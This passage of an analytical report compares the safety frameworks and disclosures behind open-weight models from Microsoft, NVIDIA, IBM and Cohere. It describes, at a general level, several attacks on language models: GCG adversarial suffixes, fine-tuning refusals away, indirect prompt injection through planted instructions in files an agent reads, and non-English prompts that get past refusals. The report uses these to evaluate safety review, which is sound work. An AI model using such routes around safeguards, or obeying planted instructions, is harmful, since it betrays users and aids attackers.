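Microsoft has also dropped its 2025 promise to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months. It now repeats the assessment when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, and it gives letting users fine-tune the model as one example. Anyone can fine-tune an open model from the day of its release, so Microsoft has in effect recognised that openness changes the risk. But this rule applies only to models that have already had one deeper assessment.

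### Heavy fine-tuning

Microsoft now also runs the first screen when it substantially fine-tunes a model, its own or another company's, using more than a third of the compute that went into the base model. If it doesn't know how much compute went into another company's model, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Because the rule is proportional, it could apply to a small model. If Microsoft had trained a small Phi model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, spending more than 10^23 on further training would require a screen of the resulting model, even though the original never needed one. Microsoft may not have intended this. The footnote that gives the default figure refers to "third-party frontier models", which suggests that Microsoft had large base models in mind, but the main rule has no such limit.

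The default figure has the opposite effect. If another developer used 10^23 FLOP on a small open model and didn't disclose it, Microsoft could use about 33 times that much on fine-tuning before the rule required a screen. The rule also doesn't cover a new small model that Microsoft makes by distillation, since that is not fine-tuning.

### Why Microsoft exempts efficient models

Microsoft gives the same reason in both versions. It develops and uses a wide range of models, many of them "optimized for characteristics such as speed and efficiency, rather than advanced capabilities", and it wants to reserve deeper inspection for the models that warrant it. It adds that its wider governance programme covers the rest.

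The explanation describes Phi well, but it doesn't distinguish a model's purpose from its capabilities. A developer can optimize a model for speed and still end up with a capable one, particularly through distillation. In 2025 Microsoft guarded against this by also considering the capabilities it expected a model to have. The screen consists of benchmark runs, so extending it to every open release would probably not cost much.

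The wider programme's rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft rewrote over the past year. Some of its requirements apply to every model, and others apply only in particular scenarios, such as frontier models. Teams answer a few factual questions about a product, and the system shows them which requirements apply. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI releases this way between July 2025 and June 2026. A separate team examined more than 450 sensitive uses, meaning those that could affect people's legal status or life opportunities, injure them or restrict their human rights.

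The programme focuses on products and how people use them, so it suits a hospital chatbot better than a file of weights with no fixed use. A weapons expert would learn little from it about the knowledge a model contains. Microsoft has added a biology research benchmark to its internal testing platform, and it works with eight outside firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft does not say whether it has used the benchmark or these specialists to test Phi.

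Microsoft's default red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, is modest. The company's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that a model's developers generally do this work themselves and that others review it before launch. Microsoft sends only models it designates as high risk to its AI Red Team, a central group independent of the developers.

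### What Microsoft has reported about Phi

Phi models have had more than that default. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the method, which goes back to Phi-3. Microsoft's AI Red Team probed each candidate model, the developers trained it further on examples addressing what the testers had found, and the cycle repeated. The testers looked for harmful content relating to current events, phishing and cybersecurity, bias, hate speech, sexual material and violence. Microsoft chose these categories from its Responsible AI Standard, and only the phishing and cybersecurity category comes close to a capability that the company now tracks.

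Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, two months before the first version of the framework. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's AI Red Team spent two weeks testing it, imitating ordinary and hostile users. The testers found it similar to Phi-3 overall and identified several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with more safety training. Phi-4 held up well against jailbreaks, encoded prompts and attacks spread over several turns. Microsoft's researchers wrote that further testing was needed across a broader range of scenarios and harms.

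One of those tests had limited value for an open model. The team used an algorithm called GCG on a Phi-3 model to generate adversarial suffixes, strings of text that break down a model's refusals, and found that they did not work on Phi-4. But GCG computes suffixes from a model's weights, so someone who has downloaded Phi-4 can run it on Phi-4 itself or fine-tune the refusals away.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), independent researchers assessed Phi-4 to grade Microsoft on an earlier set of promises. They gave credit for reporting the model's abilities and limitations, its proper uses and the results of red teaming. They gave none for safety evaluations because Microsoft had published results "but not for CBRN".

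Microsoft released Phi-4-mini in February 2025, the same month as the first version of the framework. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes safety training, red teaming, automated testing and evaluations across dozens of categories of harm. An independent team within Microsoft tested the model repeatedly during post-training, and the developers used its feedback to build new training data. They also used machine translation to extend the safety training to more languages. The report calls the safety approach for text almost identical to the one for Phi-3, which Microsoft devised before it had a framework.

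Some of those dozens of categories may well concern weapons or hacking. But these appear to be content tests like those Google reported for Gemma 4, and the approach Microsoft's researchers describe for Phi-4-mini includes nothing like the framework's second stage.

Some of Microsoft's newer small open models, such as Aion Instruct and Fara-7B, do not carry the Phi name. Microsoft designed Fara-7B, an open-weight model, specifically to operate a computer. This is relevant to the scope test because autonomy and tool use make up one of the six areas in the screen. Under the 2025 rules, a significant jump beyond the frontier in that area alone would have been enough to bring in a specialist model of any size, but it would not be enough under the 2026 rules.

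### Have the MAI models taken over the frontier role?

MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that the Microsoft AI division built from scratch, is now a more obvious candidate for frontier review than the Phi models. Microsoft first offered it to selected customers, and it has been in public preview on the company's Foundry platform since August 2026. Its weights are not available, and Microsoft lists it as proprietary, along with the image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2.

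Microsoft AI describes MAI-Thinking-1 as medium-sized, with about a trillion parameters in total and 35 billion active. In *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), Microsoft AI claims parity with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. Human raters preferred Opus 4.6 overall, by 52% to 43%, according to Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The 2025 definition required a model to have passed the frontier, which MAI-Thinking-1, though strong, had not clearly done.

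It is also unclear whether the model, Microsoft's most prominent in-house one, meets the 2026 test. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the active parameters times the training tokens. Microsoft AI trained the base model on about 33.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a little below the EU's 10^25 threshold. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which ran for thousands of steps and could have raised the total above the threshold.

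The safety testing was much more extensive than for Phi-4. Microsoft AI's testers worked through more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy areas over fifteen rounds, with five to ten turns of conversation per scenario. The AI Red Team and outside vendors then tested the model independently for risks including automated attacks and cyber misuse. They found, for instance, that the model would provide content in Yoruba or Khmer that it reliably refused in English, and the developers retrained it to close much of that gap. A separate benchmark of safe and helpful responses included CBRN as a category.

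But Microsoft AI states that structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities and uplift, the extra help a model gives an attacker, were "out of scope for this release". That statement appears in the account of the independent red teaming, so the division may have run such tests elsewhere or later, but it hasn't publicized any results. Microsoft promises in its framework to publish a model's risk classification, and Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* doesn't include one. The most likely explanation is that the model either fell outside the legal scope or showed no frontier capabilities in the first screen.

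Phi is in a weaker position than Gemma. Google can rely on its published tests of Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger in-house model, but Microsoft has published no comparable test of its own stronger model, MAI-Thinking-1, for weapons, hacking or autonomy.

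## Why does NVIDIA say it builds no frontier models, and does that fit Nemotron?

NVIDIA says it builds no frontier models because it reserves the term for a model that outperforms every other model. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest model in its generation, does not do that, so the statement is true by that definition. But it fits poorly with the rest of the document that contains it. NVIDIA also scores its models for risk from one to five, and by its table Ultra would probably score four or five, which calls for a detailed assessment and senior approval.

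### A definition with one word missing

METR counts *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), a short paper that applies from August 2025, as NVIDIA's safety framework. The paper states that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA", and adds that the company can still use its existing risk process to spot new capabilities in its advanced models.

They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose tasks are not fixed in advance and which "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models" of the day. The Seoul wording is similar, but it also includes models that *match* the most advanced ones.

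Without that word, the definition covers far fewer models. Under the Seoul text, a company that catches up with the leaders has built a frontier model, but under NVIDIA's definition it has to overtake them. If NVIDIA released a model exactly as good as the best from OpenAI or Anthropic, and just as useful to a hacker, it would not count as a frontier model. If capability could be ranked on a single scale, there would never be more than one frontier model at a time, and there would be none when two companies tied for the lead.

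Read literally, the definition also stops covering a frontier model once it is released, because the model is then among the most advanced in existence and can't exceed itself. NVIDIA presumably means to compare a model with everyone else's. Like the Seoul text, the definition leaves open whether a model has to lead in every capability or only in some.

NVIDIA adopted this wording in August 2025 and dates Ultra's development from December 2025 to April 2026, so it was not denying that Ultra existed. Simkin and colleagues also promise to review the framework regularly. The wording still needs to be checked against the models NVIDIA has released since.

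### How strong is Nemotron 3 Ultra?

NVIDIA released Ultra on 4 June 2026 under an open licence that permits commercial use. It has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. On the model card, NVIDIA (2026) calls it "frontier-scale" and lists "frontier reasoning" first among its best uses. Six months earlier, the company had promised that Ultra would have state-of-the-art accuracy in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the paper that announced the family.

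"Frontier-scale" probably refers to size. NVIDIA uses the phrase again on the card just before listing the hardware needed to run the model. "Frontier reasoning" is harder to explain that way, since it describes what the model can do.

The results in the model card's benchmark table are more modest than the card's adjectives suggest. NVIDIA compares Ultra with six other models, all open-weight and from Chinese developers. Ultra has the best score on two of more than thirty results. One tests whether a model admits ignorance instead of inventing an answer, and the other tests whether it can find information in very long texts. On the rest, Ultra is often close to the leader and sometimes well behind.

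| Test | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Best of the six rivals |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 71.9 | 74.0 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 56.4 | 67.2 (Kimi K2.6) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 26.7 | 37.7 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 3.1 | 14.0 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| OmniScience (not inventing answers) | 78.7 | 74.4 (MiniMax 2.7) |

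NVIDIA's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), mainly claims speed. It reports 5.9 times the throughput of GLM 5.1, a rival model from Zhipu, and 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6, at what it calls on-par accuracy. Taken at face value, that is a claim to match the best open models, but NVIDIA left the word "match" out of its definition of a frontier model.

The missing word makes no difference for Ultra. The Seoul definition compares a model with the most advanced models of any kind, and Ultra trails several open rivals on most tests. It therefore falls outside the Seoul definition too, at least as far as general benchmarks can show. The missing word would start to matter if a successor matched the most advanced models.

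NVIDIA is working towards frontier models, and in 2026 it launched the Nemotron Coalition, an alliance for open frontier models. It probably uses "frontier" more loosely when promoting its work than in its safety framework. Under the framework's definition, the company would be aiming to help build a downloadable model better than any other in existence. The published framework treats frontier models as something NVIDIA does not make, and has no rule for models it builds jointly with others.

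### NVIDIA's scoring table

The framework does not stop at the definition. During the design phase, staff run a preliminary risk assessment, which gives a product a model risk score from MR1 to MR5. They look at what the model is for, what it can do and how independently it acts. Simkin and colleagues illustrate this with software that detects objects in images. It carries little risk when it counts stock in a shop under human supervision, more when it identifies surgical instruments, and more again if it runs in the shop as a fully autonomous agent. (An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools instead of only answering.)

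Each of the three criteria gets its own score, and the highest becomes the model's score. The examples in the table are NVIDIA's, and the company describes the list as non-exhaustive.

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, clustering, recommendations, machine translation | Users query the model directly | Engineers document test results |
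| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning, text generation | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, a wide variety of distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed risk assessment; business unit leader approves |
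| MR5 | None listed | A wide variety of undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | Detailed risk assessment; independent committee approves |

An example of an independent committee is NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee, so "independent" evidently means independent of the team that built the model.

NVIDIA's framework gives a model with no intended industry the lowest score for use. That looks misplaced, because people can put such a model to any use, including the ones that score MR4. For general-purpose models, the other two criteria have to make up for this low score.

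NVIDIA's scope test is broader than Google's or Microsoft's. Google first asks whether a model comes near its other models, and Microsoft asks whether a frontier law covers it. NVIDIA's table doesn't consider a model's size or its rank in the field, so a small open model can reach the top score. Simkin and colleagues argue that their criteria are a better proxy for risk than compute thresholds, but concede that such a simple method has reliability problems. The choice matters for Ultra because its pre-training took roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, and a compute threshold could be set above or below that.

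### Scoring Ultra by that table

Ultra scores low on intended use, at MR1, because NVIDIA intends it for developers building agents, chatbots and other AI applications and names no industry. Someone might argue for MR2, since Ultra's tests include financial analysis.

On capabilities, "text generation" would give MR2, but that description is a poor fit for a model that NVIDIA itself calls general purpose. The card lists code, mathematics, science, tool use, long documents and work in about ten languages. If those count as a wide variety of distinct capabilities, the score is MR4. If the list is open-ended, it is MR5. MR4 is defensible because NVIDIA trained and tested many of these skills separately. However, the intended use includes "other AI-powered applications", which has no obvious boundary, and NVIDIA's researchers don't claim that their benchmarks cover everything the model can do.

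On autonomy, NVIDIA could justify MR1 if it scored only the file of weights, which does nothing on its own. But its researchers describe Ultra as ideal for "long-running autonomous agentic tasks", and they put much of their effort into making it so. They trained more than ten specialised teachers, many of them versions of Ultra with extra training in one area, and distilled their skills back into the main model. Between the first and last stages of post-training, Ultra's score rose from 34.5 to 54.0 on Terminal Bench 2.0 and from 14.3 to 44.4 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. A model built to act as an agent belongs at MR4 if a person oversees it and at MR5 if nobody has to approve its actions. The user of a downloaded model decides which applies, so NVIDIA can't assume that a person will oversee it.

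Since the highest score counts, Ultra rates MR4 on a cautious reading and MR5 on what seems the more natural one. NVIDIA could reach MR2 only by treating it as a plain text generator with no agent attached.

This creates a problem for the statement that NVIDIA develops no frontier models. Simkin and colleagues write that a frontier model would be classified as MR5. But they later describe the MR5 threshold as the threshold for "frontier models", and there it depends on undefined capabilities or high autonomy, and no longer on a comparison with the best existing models. By this second test, Ultra looks like a frontier model.

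The two passages are consistent if every frontier model is MR5 but some MR5 models are not frontier, and the later passage is loosely worded. NVIDIA probably meant this. It could then give Ultra its top risk score and still say that it builds no frontier models, but readers would have to disregard the only passage where the company links the word "frontier" to a test that its staff apply.

The smaller Nemotron models would score about as high. Nano has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and the paper *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) emphasizes its agentic abilities. NVIDIA recommends a later version, Nano Omni, which also handles images, audio and video, for agents that operate a computer. A table that puts Nano and Ultra in the same row is useful for deciding who should look at a model, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is, because a weak agent and a highly capable one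 get the same score for autonomy.

NVIDIA may have given Ultra either score, or another. Simkin and colleagues write that the company stores the relevant data from its risk evaluations in its model cards, but neither Ultra's card nor the accompanying explainability subcard includes an MR score. In the subcard, NVIDIA answers "Yes" to whether the model met its prescribed quality standards.

### What a detailed risk assessment measures

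A model at MR4 or MR5 needs a detailed risk assessment. Staff describe what the product is for, list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, add safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. They repeat the process if, for instance, the model changes significantly or a serious incident occurs. A higher score means stricter approval before the next release.

They score each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying three numbers:

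risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Likelihood runs from 1 (very low) to 4 (high). Severity is the sum of two ratings, one for how long the harm lasts and one for how suddenly it arrives. Observability is the sum of two more ratings, for how hard the hazard is to detect and how hard it is to predict. Each of these four ratings is between 0.5 and 2.

The formula doesn't measure how many people a hazard would hurt, so a chatbot that often gives wrong answers can score more than three times as high as a model that gives someone decisive help with a biological weapon. As an illustration, the weapon case might have a very low likelihood (1), harm that is permanent (2) and rapid (1), and misuse that is hard to detect (1) and random (2), which gives 1 × 3 × 3, or 9. The chatbot case might have a high likelihood (4), harm that is transient (0.5) but instantaneous (2), and errors that are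 hard to detect (1) and random (2), which gives 4 × 2.5 × 3, or 30.

Simkin and colleagues say that the exact figures matter less than how risks compare with one another, but here the comparison itself is wrong. A formula like this may work well for product faults, which are what most of NVIDIA's customers worry about, but it is a poor tool for the severe risks the Seoul commitments address. It may also be one reason the framework sets no level of risk at which NVIDIA must hold a model back. They mention "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without saying when that would be.

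They do treat frontier models differently at this stage. For ordinary products, staff draw hazards from a library compiled from incident reports and similar sources. For frontier models, they are also to stress-test the model against extreme but plausible scenarios, with four hazards in view:

- cyber attacks
- CBRN weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- discrimination on a large scale

The frontier label therefore matters. If Ultra is MR5 but not frontier, the committee must approve a detailed assessment, but it is unclear whether that assessment must cover weapons or hacking. The document also contains a general promise of comprehensive testing for systemic risks, which is not explicitly limited to frontier models.

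### Safeguards that a download removes

Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce risk once a model is available for download. In their worked example, on disinformation, three safeguards lower the risk score from 49 to 5: a filter that blocks toxic prompts, a limit on the rate of requests, and a hidden watermark in the output. (No combination of ratings on the scale gives 49, so the number is presumably a placeholder.) All three safeguards normally run in the software around a model, so someone running Ultra on their own machines could leave them out.

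The way to lower a model's rating from MR5 to MR4 has the same weakness. Ordinary safeguards do not lower a model's score. According to Simkin and colleagues, the score can fall only if NVIDIA tests the model under well-defined conditions and then technically restricts its use to those conditions. NVIDIA can do this on its own servers, but not for a copy that someone else has downloaded. Licence terms would not be a technical restriction, and Ultra's licence is permissive. If the committee rates a downloadable model MR5, it either approves the release at that level or keeps the weights private.

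Other measures in the framework also assume that NVIDIA stays in control of the model. One is to limit long tasks, web browsing and the use of software tools, the abilities NVIDIA set out to give Ultra. Another, for severe cases, is to withdraw the model from the market or delete it. If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, NVIDIA promises to restrict the weights to essential staff "initially" and to prevent unrestricted fine-tuning in NeMo Customizer, its own fine-tuning service. The framework doesn't specify what has to happen before the weights can go public, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model with other software.

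### What NVIDIA has disclosed about Ultra's safety

NVIDIA has documented Ultra's safety training in more detail than its testing. Its researchers began with about 45,000 examples compiled for Nemotron 3 Super. They assigned each prompt a policy on how to respond and generated a matching response, along with reasoning about the safety guidelines. For Ultra they translated the set into six languages, translated the results back into English, and discarded those that differed too much from the original, about 10 to 15% per language. That left about 135,000 examples. The reinforcement learning that followed also covered safety.

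They also trained one of the specialised teachers to resist indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user. In a typical exercise, a user makes a harmless request that requires the agent to open a file, such as a support ticket or a patient's notes. The file contains a planted instruction to use a different, sensitive tool, for example to alter data or send it out. An automatic check counts the attack as resisted only if the agent does not carry out the planted instruction.

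To make the attacks harder, the researchers had Nemotron 3 Super rewrite each one until it fooled Nemotron 3 Nano, and kept only those that succeeded. The researchers therefore trained Ultra on attacks tuned to beat a much smaller model. It is unclear whether this prepares Ultra for attackers who tune their prompts against Ultra itself, which anyone with the weights can do. The researchers' table of gains from distillation has no row for safety.

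NVIDIA warns in the explainability subcard that Ultra's training to follow instructions makes it more susceptible to prompt injection and jailbreaks. It adds that without effective guardrails, the consequences in an agentic system could include remote code execution, meaning that an attacker runs programs on the user's machine. The warning is serious because Ultra is meant to work as an agent.

All of this chiefly protects an honest user from a hostile third party. The Seoul commitments also cover cases where the user is the danger and the model helps, and NVIDIA's disclosures on those are thin. The card has no results for CBRN weapons or offensive hacking. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a suite of evaluations covering agentic tasks, reasoning and knowledge, conversation and instruction following, long documents, and languages. None of those areas is about dangerous capabilities. NVIDIA also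 refers readers of the card to further subcards, including one on safety, so the card is not its full disclosure.

The framework names tools that would have suited the purpose. One is WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, which is not in the benchmark suite the researchers describe. Another is Garak, NVIDIA's scanner for weaknesses in language models. Simkin and colleagues call it a highest-priority check before release, but the card doesn't mention it. NVIDIA may well have run both.

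Tests of hazardous knowledge would be especially informative because Ultra had strong training in the relevant subjects. Its model card lists post-training data that include chemistry exercises built from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like molecules, and large amounts of practice at using the command line and repairing software. The data also include an in-house set on malicious code and agentic security, presumably meant to teach the model what to refuse. Ultra could still be harmless in every domain the framework lists, but general benchmarks would not reveal a hazard if there were one.

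The refusals also don't have to survive in the version people use, because NVIDIA published the base model from before the safety training. It also released training data, recipes and practice environments, which a skilled team could use to repeat much of the agentic training without the safety examples. Cost limits who could do this with Ultra. Just running the full-precision version takes at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 processors, with about 1.5 terabytes of memory in total, which rules out most amateurs but not a company or a government. Nano, whose base model is also public, is about a twentieth of the size.

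## What review do IBM's Granite and Cohere's Command models get?

IBM and Cohere check their open models for everyday problems, such as biased output or weak security, but neither has promised to test them for the severe risks behind the Seoul commitments. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA each have a rule for telling frontier models from the rest, so a Gemma, Phi or Nemotron model can go without a review that a stronger model would get. IBM and Cohere have published no such rule, and as far as either has said, its strongest model gets the same kind of review as its smallest.

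### IBM's answer to the Seoul commitments

IBM responded on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, with a short post on its news site, *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025). Its subtitle, "IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework", suggests the document the signatories had promised, but the post claims only that IBM's existing governance and company culture fit the "core objectives" of the commitments. It doesn't define a frontier model, name a severe risk such as biological weapons, set a threshold, or describe circumstances in which IBM would hold a model back.

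METR was fairly generous at first, noting in a footnote to its March 2025 comparison that IBM and Samsung had published "similar documents". METR is blunter about IBM on its running list, but still separates it from six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

IBM arguably doesn't need to publish a framework, because the pledges cover only frontier models and the largest Granite 4.2 model has only 30 billion parameters. IBM didn't make this argument in its post, though NVIDIA has made an equivalent one in writing. IBM presented its governance programme as its response, so it's unclear whether it thinks Granite falls outside the pledges, or what it would do differently if it trained a much stronger Granite.

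### How IBM reviews Granite

IBM's Responsible Technology Board sets standards for how the company develops AI and other new technologies. Its co-chairs, Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi, compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "aren't there to stop us" but let the driver go faster. The comparison suits most products, but the Seoul commitments concern the rare case in which a company must stop developing or deploying a model, and IBM hasn't described such a case.

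AI leads in IBM's business units run a second mechanism, the Integrated Governance Program. IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance* describes how the programme standardised the way teams bring in and manage data, partly to help them comply with regulations. This lets IBM trace which data went into a model. The records help answer questions about privacy or copyright, but they are only indirect evidence of what the finished model can do.

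IBM also published a Responsible Use Guide for Granite in October 2024. According to IBM, the guide describes four steps: preparing data, training and aligning the model, evaluating it and screening it for vulnerabilities, and improving it from feedback. A test of weapons knowledge or hacking skill would belong in the third step, but IBM's summary doesn't specify what the screening covers. "Vulnerabilities" often means weaknesses that let someone get past a model's safety training, rather than dangerous knowledge the model has.

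IBM published the guide 22 months before Granite 4.2, and the models have changed a good deal since. *IBM lance Granite 4.2, les tout derniers grands modèles de langage* reports that the 30-billion-parameter version can take in up to 512,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of several novels. IBM labels the model for reasoning and tool calling on its download page, *granite-4.2-30b*. A model that can use software tools and take in that much material can attempt longer tasks than one that only answers questions, so the third step needs to cover more than it did in 2024.

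IBM's main safeguard for people who host Granite themselves is Granite Guardian, a set of separate models that detect risks in prompts and responses. (IBM called them "Granite Guardium" in the 2025 post, apparently by mistake.) They have their own collection alongside the language models in IBM's *Granite 4.2 Language Models* listing. A hospital can download both and use Guardian to screen the language model's prompts and responses, but someone who wants Granite's help with an attack would not install Guardian.

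IBM also argues that openness is a safeguard because more outsiders examine an open model, which makes them more likely to find and patch its vulnerabilities. It points to InstructLab, a project it started with Red Hat in May 2024 so that many contributors could improve language models incrementally, as they do with open-source software. Outside scrutiny probably helps with jailbreaks and biased answers, but it helps much less with dangerous capabilities. If an outsider found that a released Granite model could give real help with a pathogen, IBM could fix the next version but not the copies already on other people's machines.

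IBM is stronger on disclosing what goes into its models, as its section on data filtering for Granite 3.3 showed. It cites a Stanford University assessment that ranked Granite among the most transparent language models, and says it gives information about data sources and training methods. Knowing the training data helps people guess what a model has learned, but doesn't let them confirm it.

### What Cohere counts as a risk

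Cohere's *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) never defines a frontier model. The company writes about its models and products in general and reserves only a few steps, such as outside security testing, for "significant" or "major" releases. The framework has the broadest scope of the five companies' frameworks and covers even the smallest Command model, although not for the kind of risk that the signatories discussed at Seoul.

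Cohere sells mainly to businesses, so it reasons that a model's risk depends on how someone deploys it, who can use it and what data it can reach. Its customers use the models to search company policies, analyse contracts or answer support questions, often on their own servers. These customers consider a model safe if it produces no harmful output, and secure if outsiders can't break into their systems or data.

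Cohere divides the risks from its models into malicious use, such as help with cybercrime, and harmful output in ordinary use, such as errors that hurt a person or a group. It rates four examples by how likely and how severe the harm would be in a business setting.

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
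| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rates both malicious cases as unlikely because businesses usually control how staff use internal tools. That makes sense for a bank employee, but someone who downloads a Command model at home has no employer setting usage rules or monitoring them. Cohere notes that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. By its own method, it should separately assess the models it releases to the public, but the framework doesn't include such an assessment.

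### Why Cohere sets no capability thresholds

Cohere explains why it does not adopt the kind of capability thresholds that Google, Microsoft and others use. It argues that studies of whether such capabilities will arise and lead to real harm are immature, and often lack clear accounts of how an attack would unfold. Its main example is biological risk, where it says researchers had examined whether a model gives people access to information, but not the other steps that lead to a weapon. It adds that they had not systematically compared models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere therefore bases its release decisions on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

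In the announcement on 11 February 2025, a day after the Paris summit opened, Cohere (2025) said more bluntly that it was "not focused on speculative risks".

Cohere's complaint about method had some merit, but other developers were already addressing it. By March 2025, according to METR, Anthropic had run trials of how much access to one of its Claude models helped novices. Its threshold for weapons assistance compared an attacker with full use of the model to one with only the online resources of 2023, which is close to the comparison Cohere found missing. OpenAI had reported that, before it added safeguards, models such as deep research, its tool for compiling reports from the web, were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

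If nobody can yet estimate how much harm a capability would cause, it doesn't follow that the risk is low. That uncertainty ought to make a company more careful about publishing weights, which it can't take back.

The argument is weakest for hacking. Cohere accepts that malware is a real risk, and Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro show that hacking skill can be measured. The tests Cohere describes check for harmful output, but they don't measure how useful a model would be to an attacker who had removed its safety training.

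### Cohere's bright line

Near launch, Cohere's modelling team runs a final evaluation of a model's performance and safety. The model is ready if it shows "no significant regressions" compared with versions that Cohere has already launched, a rule the company calls its bright line. The chief executive delegates the final decision on whether a product is safe to the chief scientist.

This rule works well for catching some failures. If a new Command model gave more biased answers than the last one, staff would have to investigate and fix the problem before release. Cohere uses public benchmarks such as BOLD, a test of bias in generated text, and publishes the results. It also builds tests from its red teams' findings. In one exercise, testers found that rewording safety instructions could lead a model to ignore them, so Cohere turned their data into an evaluation and ran it on later versions.

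However, the rule can't detect a model that is dangerous because it has become more capable. Suppose an old model refuses 95 of every 100 requests for malware and writes broken code for the other five. Its successor also refuses 95 but writes working malware for the other five. The refusal rate hasn't fallen, so the new model could pass. Google's check for later versions of a model looks for gains in capability instead.

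Command A+, which Cohere released in May 2026, shows how large such gains can be. The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet* reports that it scored 85% on τ²-Bench Telecom, a test of agentic ability, up from 37% for its predecessor, Command A Reasoning. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a coding test, the score rose from 3% to 25%. Under the bright line, these results count only as improvements. Gains of this kind would prompt a company with capability thresholds to review the model again, though they don't show that Command A+ is dangerous.

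Cohere's outside testing has a similar limit. Before major releases, independent firms try to break into the containers, the software packages Cohere uses to deliver its models to customers. These tests can show whether an attacker could reach the model or its data, but not whether the model could help someone cause harm. Cohere also invites outsiders such as NIST, the US standards agency, to join some of its red-teaming exercises, which it bases on realistic uses.

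### From research weights to Apache 2.0

In its framework, Cohere doesn't discuss publishing model weights, though it says it restricts internal access to unreleased weights especially tightly. It describes supporting independent research by giving academics and non-profit groups subsidised access through its API, the online service through which customers send requests to a model. It also mentions submitting its "public models" to benchmarks and red-teaming exercises, but doesn't set out any check that a model must pass before it becomes public.

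This is a notable gap for a company that regularly publishes weights. According to Cohere's *Company News* page, Command A came out on 13 March 2025, 30 days after Cohere announced the framework. Cohere released it as research weights. Cohere describes its Aya family as multilingual research models covering more than 70 languages.

The non-commercial licence on research weights probably does reduce some of the harms in Cohere's table, since fewer firms will use the model to sort job applications or write company code. But someone who used the model to plan an attack for no money might not breach the ban on commercial use. Someone who did breach it could expect at most a legal claim, which Cohere could bring only if it learned who had the copy and what they had done with it.

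Cohere then dropped this restriction for its strongest model, Command A+. Cohere (2026) released it on 20 May 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence and presented it as a model for critical infrastructure in organisations that want control over their own systems and data. VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* reports Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, as saying that this was the first time the company had used that licence in full.

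According to Cohere's documentation, customers who obtain Command A+ from the company sign commercial agreements that include its Usage Policy. People who download the open version get it under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The change of licence matters mainly for ordinary use, because many more businesses can now run the model without a contract or any contact with Cohere.

Cohere's commercial customers often run its models privately too, and then Cohere can't see what they do. Under its framework, Cohere makes sure these customers understand that monitoring is their responsibility. That depends on Cohere knowing who the customer is, and there may be no customer to talk to when someone downloads a model from Hugging Face, the site where developers share models.

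Command A+ is also easy to run for its size. It has 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active. Cohere offers a version that stores most parameters at 4-bit precision to save memory, and reports a negligible loss of quality. That version runs on a single NVIDIA B200 processor, and its page alone showed about 86,000 downloads in a month.

Cohere has disclosed little about the safety of Command A+ where a downloader would look first. The model card, Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4* (2026), covers the design, the hardware, the languages and how to connect the model to tools. It reports no safety evaluation, not even the bias tests that Cohere says it publishes. Cohere's documentation mentions filtering toxic or harmful content out of the training data but gives no test results. Cohere may have published some elsewhere, and the model card refers readers to a blog post for more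 detail.

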